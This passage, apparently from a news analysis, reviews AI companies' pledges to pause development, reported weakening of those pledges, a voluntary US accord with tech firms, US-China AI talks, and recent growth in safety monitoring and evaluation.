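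Anthropic committed to taking only the first of the three steps without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Outside evaluators may find problems that justify a pause, but having them doesn't itself slow any company down. Coordination is harder because each company can lose business by stopping alone. In February, according to Semafor, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

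Governments have not made up for this. On 29 September, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI and signed an accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The United States and China have agreed to talks on AI, which is a start on the cooperation Amodei asked for but doesn't limit what anyone builds.

The clearest changes since October have been in monitoring and evaluation, such as OpenAI's new safety reviews and METR's study of Anthropic. Builders and theorists can both support this work because it helps whether or not progress is gradual. But they may disagree about how bad a result has to be before a company should stop.
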